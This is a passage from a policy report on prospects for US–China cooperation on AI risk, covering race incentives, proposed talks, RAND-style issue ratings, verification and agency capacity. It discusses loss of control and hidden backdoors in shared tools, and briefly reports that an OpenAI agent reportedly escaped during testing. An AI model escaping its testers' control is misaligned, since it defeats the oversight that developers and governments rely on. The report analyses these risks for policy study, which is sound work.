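*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security in Washington, considers how the rivalry might change. Stokes assumes that AGI is close or already exists, and asks what the two governments would then do. He doesn't predict whether or when anyone will build it.

Stokes describes five ways AGI could affect the balance of power. Economic growth, control over information and new military capabilities could each give one country an advantage. Large-scale loss of control is the main shared danger, and AGI's political effects could help or hurt either side. He doesn't think building AGI would automatically make a country dominant, because the country would still have to use it for valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and sometimes that would fail.

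He also finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but doesn't guide Chinese AI work the way it guides Silicon Valley's, and may never do so. If he is right, an analyst who rates the stakes of AGI as "high" for both countries may be overstating how much AGI matters to China.

Stokes divides the arrival of AGI into four phases: both states are pursuing it, one is about to reach it, only one has it, and both have it. The race models suggest how each government's choices change from phase to phase.

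While both countries are pursuing AGI and neither is sure of winning, each has some reason to accept limits as insurance against losing. That reason weakens as one of them pulls ahead. The trailing country may then consider sabotage, which becomes more tempting as the gap grows. In the earlier example for RAND's race model, coming first was worth 80 points more than coming second. If the trailing country has a 40% chance of coming first and sabotage would make the odds even, sabotage is worth 0.1 × 80, or 8 points, before subtracting the harm from retaliation. If its chance has fallen to 10%, the same sabotage is worth 0.4 × 80, or 32 points.

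China Books Review's *Before parity* makes the same argument about China, saying that China's incentive for sabotage grows the further behind it believes it is. Stokes applies the argument to the United States too. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* that Stokes writes that a state in second place could sabotage the leader's systems through infiltrators or cyberattacks, and that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Stokes also wants Washington to consider whether it would ever bomb Chinese data centres to stop China from building AGI. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, replied that such strikes could start a war between two nuclear powers.

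While only one country has AGI, it has little reason to give up its lead, and the other has a strong reason to steal the technology. Stokes advises the United States to prepare to steal it if China develops AGI first. Once both countries have AGI, most of the advantage of being first is gone, and the situation looks more like the nuclear rivalry after 1949, when the United States and the Soviet Union both had the bomb and could begin to discuss rules for living with it. But each country would then have powerful systems that could fail, so the shared danger might be greater than before.

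Stokes warns that the phases could be hard to tell apart if AGI arrives gradually or if outsiders can't see it arrive. A government would then act on its best guess about how close its rival was, so a false report that the rival had nearly built AGI could start the most dangerous phase.

His recommendations include a diplomatic channel with China on AI and an exercise to test when the United States might intervene to stop China. Washington could sensibly do both, but Chinese officials who read the list would have good reason to doubt the motives behind the channel.

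### Risk reduction without trust

When Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start government talks on AI, analysts disagreed about what the talks should try to achieve. Just before the summit, Ryan Hass and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, had argued for a narrow agenda in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, in which Hass interviewed Chan.

Chan argues that terrorists and criminals could use AI to attack either country, so both have a security interest in stopping them. He thinks the two countries can do this without broad trust or any compromise on national interests. He proposes non-binding guidelines on what frontier models should refuse to do, limited sharing of information about attempted misuse, and an emergency hotline. He doesn't expect either side to accept binding limits on military AI.

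His best argument for common guidelines is what he calls "safety arbitrage". If American models refuse to help with a pathogen and Chinese ones don't, a terrorist will use a Chinese one. Each country's safeguards are therefore more effective when the other has them too. This gives both governments a reason to care about each other's rules that they wouldn't have if each model could harm only its own country.

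Brookings has long run a Track II dialogue with Tsinghua University on AI and national security. Its *From Geneva* (2026) says the dialogue has survived on "mutual interest, not mutual trust". But unofficial experts can keep talking more easily than governments can, because they have nothing to concede.

MacCarthy and Schonander, also writing for Brookings, want the official talks to be even more modest. Technical experts from both governments would meet regularly to compare how they test models and reduce risks, starting with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and unreliable systems that might damage critical infrastructure. Neither side would make its own precautions depend on the other's. MacCarthy and Schonander call this approach "parallel," a term they borrow from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. They don't want the two governments to aim for anything as ambitious as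 shared norms.

Chan wants both countries to adopt a common baseline, which may require one of them to change its rules. But under the parallel approach, each government does only what it already thinks wise, so the result is closer to Keohane's harmony than to cooperation. The meetings could still affect policy by changing what a government thinks wise. For example, a Chinese regulator who saw convincing evidence that a model could help novices make a pathogen might tighten the rules without receiving anything in return.

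### Talks that would constrain China

MacCarthy and Schonander quote Chris McGuire, who served in the Biden administration, as saying that one goal of the US–China talks should be safety agreements that would probably limit Chinese AI development to some extent, along with "modest constraints" on American AI. He also wants the United States to tighten its export controls to keep the largest possible lead. He thinks it can do this while cooperating on safety, and he would leave export controls out of the safety talks.

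MacCarthy and Schonander reply that McGuire treats the talks as an arms control negotiation. They think limits on releasing models should come only after the two sides have rebuilt a minimum of trust, if at all. They agree with him that export controls belong outside the talks, but object to using safety talks to hold back Chinese AI, as export controls are meant to. They also warn that Beijing would see pressure to give up open-source models as an attack on its competitiveness.

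Their reply is persuasive about what Beijing is likely to accept. If Washington says it wants the largest possible lead and then proposes safety limits on Chinese models, Chinese officials will suspect that the limits are meant to protect that lead. But McGuire is right that exchanging good practice doesn't address the hardest problem. If both governments race because each fears the other will, learning how the other tests its models won't stop them.

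Other proposals fall between these positions. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, thinks the talks could create a "crisis management mechanism" with agreed red lines on matters such as cyber operations and model theft. China Books Review suggests a trade in which Anthropic's engineers would test selected Chinese firms' software with Mythos, the company's model for finding security flaws, in return for Chinese restraint over tighter chip controls. MacCarthy and Schonander oppose any such exchange, and Triolo calls Chinese access to American models "politically radioactive" in Washington.

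### The view from Chinese experts

Xiao, writing from Tsinghua, shares much of Chan's agenda. Xiao sees misuse by non-state actors as the clearest opportunity for early cooperation, starting with cyberattacks and biology. The two governments could agree on kinds of infrastructure that deserve protection and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities. To address malfunctions, a joint working group could compare methods for testing models and reporting incidents. Xiao would begin with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies and later build a fuller crisis system.

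Xiao's proposal differs from the American ones mainly in its conditions for success. Xiao thinks the obstacles are more political than technical, and asks both sides to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before they meet. The Brookings paper would keep export controls out of the talks, but it doesn't ask Washington to time new controls around them. American officials who see chip controls as vital are unlikely to delay them for talks about testing. If Beijing insisted on a delay, a dispute over advantage would block talks about a shared danger, which RAND calls issue linkage.

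Xiao also criticises Beijing for not publishing clear aims for the dialogue, which has left the United States to shape much of the agenda. Chinese officials and experts have tended to favour a broad agenda. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks should stop powerful models from reaching non-state actors, while China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, spoke of a "race to the top" on safety, according to AI Safety in China. The newsletter also reported that Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister, had called for cooperation on catastrophic risks. A broad agenda could mean that Beijing takes more of the dangers seriously, but RAND found that governments endorse broad aims easily, and the narrower American list would be easier to act on.

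*Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, published by Xiao's Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua, supports the more hopeful reading. It describes Track II talks on loss of control, cyberattacks and biological risks, and reports that many experts on both sides have similar concerns. This is useful evidence about experts, but people who attend such talks probably worry more about AI than most officials in either capital, so their agreement may exaggerate how closely the governments agree.

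### Those who expect Beijing to exploit the talks

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject all limits on AI in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy. They argue that China benefits from treaties because other countries enforce them by law while China protects its own market. They expect it to seek the same one-sided arrangement in technology. They also think the race over AI reflects a deeper disagreement about how to organise the world, and that an agreement on AI would not remove that disagreement.

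Other sceptics worry about delay or the loss of technology. In Feng's account of the nuclear talks, Beijing uses the promise of dialogue to win concessions, and it could do the same with AI. Discussing safety methods could also give away useful knowledge, a risk that even supporters of talks acknowledge. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) advises against sharing the specialised knowledge that goes into models in fields such as biology, and wants American officials to consult AI companies before deciding what to discuss.

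The sceptics have a strong case against agreements that limit what each country can build. If the United States complied and China didn't, the United States would lose ground, and the Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a government can violate such an agreement for decades. Their case is much weaker against a hotline or warnings about dangerous models. China would gain little by not answering a hotline call, and the United States would know immediately.

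Dodge and Hochberg's larger claim about world order also proves less than they suggest. Washington and Moscow disagreed just as deeply about how to organise the world, yet they set up the hotline and followed rules for their warships. A forecaster who relied on whether the two governments agreed about world order would have predicted neither form of cooperation.

### Why "AI" has no single rating

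These analysts are often discussing different issues when they seem to disagree about China, so all of them could be right about their own subject. Chan is mainly thinking about terrorists, while McGuire, and Dodge and Hochberg, are thinking about the capabilities of the two countries' best models.

A single model can raise several of these issues at once. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Mythos had found unknown flaws in software. It withheld the model from the public, then let selected organisations use it to protect their systems. MacCarthy and Schonander report that the group grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and that the announcement was the turning point in the effort to restart US–China talks. The two governments had a reason to talk about misuse, because a criminal with such a model would threaten both countries. They also had a reason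 to compete over cyber operations, since an intelligence agency with one would threaten mainly its rivals.

Any overall rating would depend on how an analyst weighed the issues. Suppose two analysts agree that cooperation is likely on four issues and unlikely on two, one of which is the pace of development. The first analyst counts the issues and calls the prospects for AI fairly good. The second calls them poor because the pace of development seems more important than everything else. No event could show which of them was right, because they differ only in how they weigh the issues.

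### Six issues on RAND's scale

The ratings below are this report's own illustration, using RAND's definitions of alignment and stakes. They also cover the United States, which RAND's study did not rate, and show whether shared danger or advantage makes up the larger part of the stakes.

The last column of the table forecasts "low" cooperation if alignment is "no", if the stakes are "low" for either government, or if advantage outweighs shared danger. Otherwise it forecasts "medium". It never forecasts "high", because RAND's only "high" rating for cooperation did not match what happened.

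| Issue | Alignment | US stakes | China's stakes | Larger part | Reason | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use | Yes | High | High | Shared danger | Neither wants a machine to start a nuclear war | Medium |
| Terrorist misuse | Yes | High | Medium | Shared danger | Terrorists could attack either country | Medium |
| Loss of control | Yes | Medium | Medium | Shared danger | A system that nobody controls gives neither side a lead | Medium |
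| Incident warnings | Mixed | Medium | Medium | Shared danger | Both fear a misread accident, but each would rather receive warnings than give them | Medium |
| State cyber operations | Mixed | High | High | Advantage | Each wants secure networks at home and access to the other's | Low |
| Limits on the pace of frontier AI | Mixed | High | High | Advantage | Each would benefit if only the other slowed down | Low |

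The formula is crude. It would have predicted "low" cooperation from China on organised crime, where Beijing's stakes were low, but its cooperation reached "medium". The "low" ratings for stakes therefore deserve less confidence than the rest of the formula. "Medium" also covers a wide range of conduct, from a joint statement to regular exchanges that one side sometimes suspends.

Asia Society expects the official talks to take up the issues in a similar order. It foresees a process of at least one to two years rather than a single arms control treaty. The talks would begin with cyber and biological misuse and may later include loss of control. This similarity supports the ratings only mildly, because both rest on much the same public evidence.

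### Where one rating changes the forecast

The forecasts for nuclear use and incident warnings are fairly stable. Beijing has long avoided serious discussion of its nuclear forces, so a cautious analyst might change the alignment rating for human control of nuclear use from "yes" to "mixed", but the forecast would remain "medium". In 2024 Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which already fits the lower end of a "medium" forecast.

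That statement may be less of a success than it looks. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither government made its policy depend on the other's, and that they negotiated only when and how to announce their policies. Each would probably have kept humans in control anyway. But Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?* argues that relations were so bad that even a common-sense statement was needed, and that it may show a way to discuss other military uses of AI. It would be better evidence of cooperation if each side explained how its officers check an AI system's output before they advise a leader to launch.

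On incident warnings, an analyst could change "mixed" to "yes", or raise either country's stakes to "high", without changing the forecast. Lowering the forecast to "low" would take a bigger revision, such as deciding that one government considers the warnings a minor issue, or that the advantage of hiding accidents outweighs the shared danger. The more likely problem, which the ratings can't predict, is that Beijing would value the channel but still close it during a crisis over Taiwan, as it did with military channels in 2022.

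The forecast for terrorist misuse is less certain. In 2020, RAND rated China's stakes "low" on both terrorism issues it assessed, and applying that rating to AI would lower the forecast to "low". "Medium" seems more reasonable now, because a pathogen could spread to China from anywhere and Chinese regulators have begun to address the danger in their technical documents. Still, an analyst who thought those documents were mainly for show could defend the lower rating.

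The forecast for loss of control depends mostly on Washington. Trump's AI Action Plan calls for research on controlling AI systems, which supports rating American stakes "medium", but Trump himself dismissed warnings of catastrophe in September 2026. If his view decides policy, American stakes are "low" and so is the forecast. Raising China's stakes to "high", which Xi's speeches might justify, would not change the forecast.

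RAND's scale is also hard to apply to loss of control. Losing control of AI could threaten a state's survival, but governments disagree about whether it will happen. An analyst rating the size of the possible loss would choose "high", while one rating how much attention leaders give the risk might choose "low". The table's "medium" is a compromise between the two.

The forecast for state cyber operations depends more on how the issue is worded than on any rating. Neither government will give up spying, but both might agree to leave hospitals and power grids alone in peacetime, as Xiao's list of protected infrastructure would require. On that narrower issue, shared danger could outweigh advantage and raise the forecast to "medium". A 2015 pledge gives reason for caution. Barack Obama and Xi agreed that their governments would not steal trade secrets online to help their companies. ChinaTalk's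 *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* explains that the wording depended on a government's "intent", which neither side trusted the other to judge. A rule listing off-limits targets would avoid that problem, though investigators would still have to identify the attacker.

The stakes are highest and the disagreement is sharpest over limits on the pace of frontier AI. The RAND race model described earlier suggests that incentives will favour acceleration until the two countries have ways to coordinate. Beijing dismissed American calls for a slowdown, so an analyst could change the alignment rating to "no", but the forecast of cooperation would stay "low".

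*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that this misjudges the two countries' interests. A state losing a race to build AI far beyond human ability could be driven to attack, and players in one war game about such a race regularly went to war when they fell behind. Given that risk, mutual restraint would serve both countries better than racing. If that is right, the shared danger outweighs the advantage either country could gain, and the forecast rises to "medium". Pressure to discuss the subject grew in September 2026. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged officials to raise it at their next meeting, and the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the leaders' agenda.

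The disagreement is partly about what analysts should measure. *The Manhattan Trap* describes what the two governments would want if they accepted its account of the risks, while RAND's scale measures the interests they state. Governments act on what they believe, so "low" is the better forecast for now. That forecast could change quickly if both governments came to believe that winning the race would mean fighting a war.

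## Factors the two predictors leave out

A forecast of "medium" cooperation on terrorist misuse assumes that two governments with a common aim can act on it, but several obstacles may prevent that. Joint work on safety could give the rival useful knowledge, and each side may be unable to check what the other does. The companies and agencies that would have to carry out a deal may be unable or unwilling to do so, and the technology may change before negotiations end. Cohen and colleagues' list of eight obstacles covers only some of these problems, and they drew it up for a study that did not include AI.

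### What safety research gives away

The US government can want Chinese AI to be safer without wanting Americans to help, because many safety techniques also make a system more useful. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives several examples. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common technique that trains a system on people's ratings of its answers, can teach Communist Party ideology as easily as any other values. A test of how well a model helps with cyberattacks can also be used to train models to help with them. Research into what happens inside a model, which is meant to show whether the model is safe, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which are especially valuable to Chinese developers because they have fewer advanced chips.

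A technique that adds nothing to a model's abilities may still change how people use the model. RAND's commentary compares safety methods to seatbelts and brakes, which could help Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously". American officials had a similar fear about giving Pakistan nuclear locks: better control over launches would encourage it to keep its weapons at higher readiness, raising the overall risk. Ding Xuexiang also used the image of brakes at Davos, but to argue for safety.

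Chinese researchers will probably make most of these discoveries anyway. RAND's commentary accepts that this is partly true but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress at the leading companies speeds up. Knowledge also reaches China without official talks. CNAS (2026) describes Chinese campaigns to extract the abilities of American models through distillation, and American companies publish a good deal of safety research. A government weighing a joint project should therefore count only the knowledge the project would add.

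*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares four areas of research by four risks of cooperation. Joint work could advance AI in general, including its dangerous abilities, or it could help the rival in particular. It could also expose other secrets. For example, a study of how AI might attack a country's networks would need details of those networks. Finally, it could give a partner a chance to do harm, such as by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

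| Research area | Advances AI generally | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate | Moderate | Minimal/moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

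Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident. They mostly record what both sides already know, so a rival learns very little from them. Governments sometimes use standard-setting to favour their own companies, but that is a familiar problem in many industries.

Verification means checking a claim someone has already made. Confirming that a company trained its model on the data it named is a narrower task than finding out what data it used. The two sides can agree beforehand which facts to check, so the research need not improve anyone's models. But a partner might hide a flaw in a jointly built tool to fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders who find flaws.

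Evaluations, which test what a model can do, are harder to separate from methods for improving it. Researchers found that telling language models to "think step by step" raised their performance on many tasks, and some developers then built the instruction into their products. Joint tests of a model's weapons or hacking abilities would also require specialists to share what they know about attacks. Shared infrastructure, such as a computer cluster, can be used for almost anything, including developing dangerous systems.

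These ratings are the researchers' judgments, and no area is rated worse than "moderate" on any risk. If "minimal" counts as 0, "minimal/moderate" as 1 and "moderate" as 2, protocols total 0, verification 2, evaluations 5 and infrastructure 6. The exact order depends on weighting the four risks equally, but a government that cared only about its rival's capabilities would still prefer protocols and verification to evaluations and infrastructure.

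Bucknall and colleagues compare the risks of cooperating in each area but not the benefits, and the areas with larger benefits may well carry larger risks. Sharing protocols reveals little because they contain little that is new. Joint tests of whether a model helps novices make a pathogen would much more directly address a danger that both countries fear, but they would spread knowledge that both want to keep secret. Verification research partly avoids this trade-off, because a new way of checking a claim can be valuable without making any model more capable.

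RAND's commentary also favours less technical subjects, such as risk management, incident reporting and "red lines" that mark when a system's behaviour deserves more concern. The United States might learn more than it teaches on some of these subjects. When the commentary appeared, all three of China's regulations on AI systems required some form of incident reporting, while American officials were still debating how to design it.

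The fear of a hidden backdoor is a form of distrust, which is on RAND's list of obstacles. But knowledge can leak even when a partner is honest, because engineers who learn a method for a safety project can't forget it when they build a product. Such leakage is closer to the concern with relative gains. Cohen and colleagues would treat leakage as a drawback or side effect of cooperation, so their list of obstacles mostly leaves it out.

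### Checking without revealing too much

Even if rivals can safely study verification together, they may be unable to use it on each other. Coe and Vaynman argue that an arms control deal is impossible, however much both sides want one, if one side would need to see more to be reassured than the other can safely show.

After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors looking for banned weapons in Iraq learned a great deal about Saddam Hussein's security services, and American intelligence used the inspections to spy on those services. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed some of the services' sites. Saddam would therefore have had a reason to keep inspectors out even if Iraq had given up every banned weapon.

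American AI policy already shows, on a small scale, how secrecy could complicate an agreement with China. The executive order of June 2026 provides for a benchmark of cyber capabilities to decide which models deserve special review. According to Asia Society, the benchmark would be classified because publishing the thresholds could reveal sensitive information about American cyber operations. Beijing would need to know the thresholds to tell which models an agreement covered, but Chinese intelligence would then learn what American agencies consider dangerous.

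Vaynman and Volpe explain why cooperation is much harder for some technologies with both civilian and military uses than for others. They look at how easily an outsider can tell the two uses apart and how widely the technology is used across the economy and the armed forces. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely. If the technology is also widespread, close inspection will reveal many other things that a state wants to hide. Long-range missiles are fairly easy to monitor because a silo has no civilian use and a satellite can count silos without learning much else. Cooperation is hardest when a technology's uses look alike and it is found throughout the economy.

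Frontier AI is hard to monitor. The same data centre can train a chatbot, search for software flaws and answer a bank's customers, and nobody can tell from outside which it is doing. Inspectors who went inside to find out might also see commercial secrets and military work.

A July 2026 paper for the National Institute for Public Policy concludes that the arms control method of counting and capping weapons doesn't suit AI. It describes AI as a general-purpose capability and says the real competition is over inputs such as computing power, chip factories and talent. This is a fair objection to counting models, since anyone with the files can copy them. But advanced chips are physical objects that only a few companies make, so inspectors could count at least one of these inputs.

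Suppose every registered chip kept a tamper-proof record of its work and inspectors could examine chips chosen at random. If a forbidden training run used 1% of a country's registered chips, inspectors who checked 300 at random would find at least one of them about 95% of the time. They would learn roughly how much computing power a project used without seeing the model or its data. But they would miss unregistered chips and chips rented in other countries. Chinese companies were renting chips abroad before the United States tightened its rules in November 2026.

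The tools for checking compliance with limits on AI were at an early stage when Bucknall and colleagues reviewed them in 2025. Chips would have to resist physical tampering, and spot checks on shipments might serve as a backup. Inspectors in a data centre might also learn about its hardware's weaknesses and the building's security. Some designs would reduce that problem by using a device that works with any chip. Mathematical proofs that a system meets its specification were inadequate for language models and for agents that deal with people. By late 2026 the United States and China had not agreed on any limit that would use these methods.

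A common rule on what public models should refuse would need far less inspection than a rule on what companies may train. Anyone can download many of the leading Chinese models, so American officials can test whether they refuse to help with a pathogen. Most Cold War agreements relied on this kind of outside observation. Beijing has a harder task, because several leading American companies don't offer their models in China. Neither government can test the models that the other country's companies keep for internal use.

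Officials who can't verify what the other country is doing have to guess. In September 2026, Bessent rejected a pause in AI development, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", in remarks quoted by the Center for American Progress. He may be right, but without verification, neither he nor his critics could tell whether China had paused, even if Beijing promised to.

Verification is a separate problem from distrust, the closest obstacle on RAND's list. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other deeply but still limited their missiles, because each could count the other's. Two friendlier governments might be unable to agree on AI because neither could tell what the other was training. RAND's list partly covers verification, since it includes limits on a state's capability, which could include a lack of verification tools. It leaves out the risk that a tool good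 enough to reassure one side may reveal too much about the other.

### Companies and agencies

RAND's ratings describe what governments want, but many of the people who would have to carry out an AI agreement work for private companies. Asia Society notes that small teams at the leading developers hold the expertise in building and testing frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, evaluate their advanced models, but they do so voluntarily. CNAS counts at least seven Chinese developers of advanced systems. If an agreement needed those five US companies and seven Chinese developers to comply, and each had an independent 95% chance of doing so, the chance that all 12 would comply would be about 54%.

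Companies and researchers can also cooperate when their governments don't, so a forecast based only on official dealings can miss some cooperation. American and Chinese researchers work together more than those of any other two countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues, and in 2017 China overtook Britain as American researchers' main foreign partner in AI safety. Most American papers on the subject still have no foreign co-author. When an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing, a Chinese company's model helped to contain it without any agreement between the two governments.

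Asia Society mainly argues that government agencies have an "expertise-authority gap", in which the agencies that know how to test models lack power and the powerful ones lack that knowledge. CAISI has the largest pool of testing expertise in the US government but can't stop a company from releasing a model. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked for Anthropic. Two months later, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations. The National Security Agency has influence and technical skill, but an intelligence service is an awkward partner for first talks with China.

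China has a similar gap. The Cyberspace Administration decides which generative AI services may operate, and the industry ministry handles technical standards, but no agency specialises in judging the risks of frontier models. The China AI Safety and Development Association is a network, and some of its members test models, but the association itself doesn't. The foreign ministry represents China in talks on AI, but it lacks the rank, budget and technical knowledge to direct the regulators, economic planners or armed forces.

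Asia Society argues that leaders' promises produce "a channel, not a process" unless there are agencies that can test models and follow through. It cites the official dialogue on AI that the two governments opened in Geneva in May 2024. The dialogue ended when the American administration changed, which Asia Society says happened because diplomats and White House staff had run it, rather than institutions with technical capacity and authority over frontier models.

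This is only one case, and the new administration disliked much of its predecessor's AI policy, so it might have dropped the talks whoever had been running them. But CAISI's survival gives Asia Society's argument some support. The centre, which began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute, kept much of the same work under a new name after the change of government, while the Geneva channel ended.

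Agencies are often weak because leaders haven't cared enough to strengthen them, so the gap may partly be a sign that the stakes have been lower than the speeches suggest. Asia Society itself also thinks that talks might strengthen China's agencies by pushing it to concentrate its testing in fewer, more powerful bodies. How much the gap matters depends on the deal. An incident channel needs officials who will answer and pass a warning on, while a common testing standard needs competent laboratories in both countries.

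RAND's list of obstacles covers agencies better than it covers the other missing factors, because it includes legal constraints and limits on capability and organisation, both of which apply here. For instance, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is one of China's stronger testing bodies, but its place on an American trade blacklist would make its participation awkward. The list covers companies less well. They resemble the third parties whose consent a deal may need, but they would also have to do most of the work.

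Cohen and colleagues rank legal and organisational problems among the easier ones, because governments can pass laws and move money. This ranking looks too hopeful for AI, because governments took years to build institutions for nuclear technology and AI developers release new models every few months.

### Ratings that go out of date

Ratings of a country's stakes in AI risk can change within months, while a rating of Russia's stakes in the Balkans might hold for a decade. Beijing's main worry moved from deepfakes and child safety to hacking when the newest models appeared, so an analyst could have rated China's stakes in frontier AI risk differently in early 2026 than in September of that year.

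The terms of an agreement can also become outdated. Suppose the two governments cap the computing power for any one training run at an eighth of what a dangerous model would need. If better methods halve that requirement every year, the cap stops working after three years, even if everyone obeys it. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) finds that controls on dangerous AI capabilities can weaken even when policy stays the same. Export controls and similar tools may delay the spread of the technology without containing it permanently.

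Sytsma concludes that, in the long run, controlling the things people need to cause harm with a model matters more than controlling the model. For pathogens, that could mean controlling laboratory equipment and made-to-order DNA. An agreement between Washington and Beijing on those might last longer than one on models, and it would not require either country to slow its AI companies.

The balance between the two countries can also shift during the talks, so they might agree about the danger and still disagree about when to sign. Suppose the United States is six months ahead when negotiations start and China gains a month every two months. A freeze at the start would favour the United States, but after a year its lead would be gone. China would therefore have a reason to prolong the talks, and the United States would have a reason to hurry them. If the United States were pulling further ahead,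 these incentives would be reversed.

The National Institute for Public Policy paper argues that China is behind in models and hardware, so it gains by slowing everyone else while it tries to speed up. But a freeze that China obeyed would keep it in second place. The strategy works only if China can break the rules undetected, so the paper's objection weakens as verification improves.

Officials who fear they are running out of time may be less willing to cooperate. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought was left, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who believed that the first country to build it would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the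 government's usual procedures. Exercises can't show what real officials would do, but these suggest that agencies able to test models and keep agreements might lose influence when the danger seemed greatest.

None of RAND's eight obstacles covers speed. "Lack of immediacy" describes leaders who don't treat an issue as a priority, but leaders who care a great deal about AI may still act on an assessment that is six months out of date.

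Negotiators can make an agreement last longer by basing it on triggers instead of fixed limits, such as a cap on computing power. RAND's commentary includes "if-then commitments" among the safer subjects for talks with China. Under these, a developer or government promises certain precautions once a model reaches a given level of ability. The Center for American Progress similarly wants Washington and Beijing to define in advance what kind of threat would justify slowing frontier AI. But both sides have to accept the test that sets off the trigger, and such tests are among the hardest things for rivals to share.

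### The case for a simple first step

Cohen and colleagues used alignment and stakes to help judge the prospects for cooperation on all 22 issues, then asked what might stand in the way. They wrote that overlapping interests do not necessarily make countries likely to cooperate in practice. Leakage and verification are reasons to improve the second step, but they don't show that the first is wrong.

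A forecaster could also use alignment as a first screen and drop the issues on which interests are opposed. Above all, the screen should keep issues on which cooperation is possible. It does so on RAND's ratings, since all six cases with opposed interests had low cooperation. But it removes only those six of the 40 rated cases, which raises the share with medium or high cooperation from 45% to 53%. A forecaster would therefore have to rely mostly on the obstacles to sort the cases. The study's summary tables have no column for obstacles, so readers can't see how well they explain the remaining differences.

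Simplicity also has advantages. In the tests on European Union decisions, a weighted average of governments' positions did about as well as far more elaborate models. An analyst who rated leakage, verification, actors and speed on three levels each would have 81 possible combinations and only a handful of cases to learn from, and so could explain any outcome after the event.

A forecaster can avoid this by asking how each of the four factors applies to a particular proposal, without combining them into a score. The answers below are rough judgments.

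| Proposal | What it would give away | Can the other side check? | Who must act | How quickly it dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings about AI incidents | Little | Only if a hidden accident comes to light | Companies and governments | Slowly |
| Common rules on what public models refuse | Little | Largely, by testing the models | Companies | Fairly quickly |
| Joint tests for help with pathogens | A good deal | Yes, because both take part | Specialists in agencies and companies | Quickly |
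| A cap on computing power for training | Some, through inspections | Not yet reliably | Companies and data centre owners | Quickly |

Common refusal rules and joint pathogen tests both aim to keep terrorists from using AI to make a weapon. Each government's interests and stakes are therefore the same for both measures, and the two predictors would give the same forecast. But the rules look much easier to agree on, because they reveal less and each side can check many of the results from outside.

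Incident warnings do well on most counts, but a government that wanted to hide an accident could say nothing. A warning channel would still be useful for accidents about to cross a border, when saying nothing would also hurt the country that stayed silent.

### Preparing before a deal is possible

Some of these problems take years to solve, so governments that wait until both want a deal may be unable to make one. *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security*, a RAND paper from May 2026, proposes five lines of effort for keeping open the option of later engagement with China, on the premise that doing so serves American interests, according to a summary of the same name on the public discussion site Society Speaks (2026). Washington could accept this argument for contingency planning while expecting no cooperation in the near future.

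Nuclear history gives the idea some support. According to RAND's 2025 commentary, earlier contacts between experts helped the United States share the idea of nuclear locks with the Soviet Union, while a lack of such contacts hindered sharing with China and Pakistan, even though circumstances tended to favour it. The hotline followed the Cuban missile crisis within eight months, which shows how suddenly an opportunity can arise. If an AI accident made the two governments unusually willing to cooperate for a year, but a testing method that both trusted took two years to develop, they would miss their chance unless somebody had already started work on it.

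Verification research suits this kind of preparation because it takes a long time and reveals relatively little. Both countries could also decide which agencies would deal with each other. Asia Society describes an American precedent for sharing a safeguard while protecting the knowledge behind it. Since April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top-secret setting. The agency and the company then built a filter to guard against nuclear misuse, and they are sharing the method with other developers through an industry body. Sharing the method with Chinese companies would be a much harder decision, but would not require disclosing the secret tests.

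Preparation has drawbacks too. Meetings between experts can leak knowledge, and those who expect Beijing to exploit talks would see these meetings as another chance for it to do so. Still, the drawbacks of a few regular contacts are very small compared with those of improvising during an emergency. Even such contacts were scarce in 2026. Asia Society reports that American officials, including CAISI's, had not engaged seriously with China's AI safety experts, even at international meetings that both attended. If an accident made both governments want joint tests immediately, few of the people who would have to run them would know whom to contact.

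## US–China dealings on AI since 2023

The United States and China have tried on and off since 2023 to build the contacts they would need in an AI emergency. Leaders and ministers have made most of the agreements, usually at summits, and much of the record consists of single sentences in official statements. The record still shows which subjects the two governments could agree on and what they gave up to reach agreement.

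### From Bletchley to Geneva

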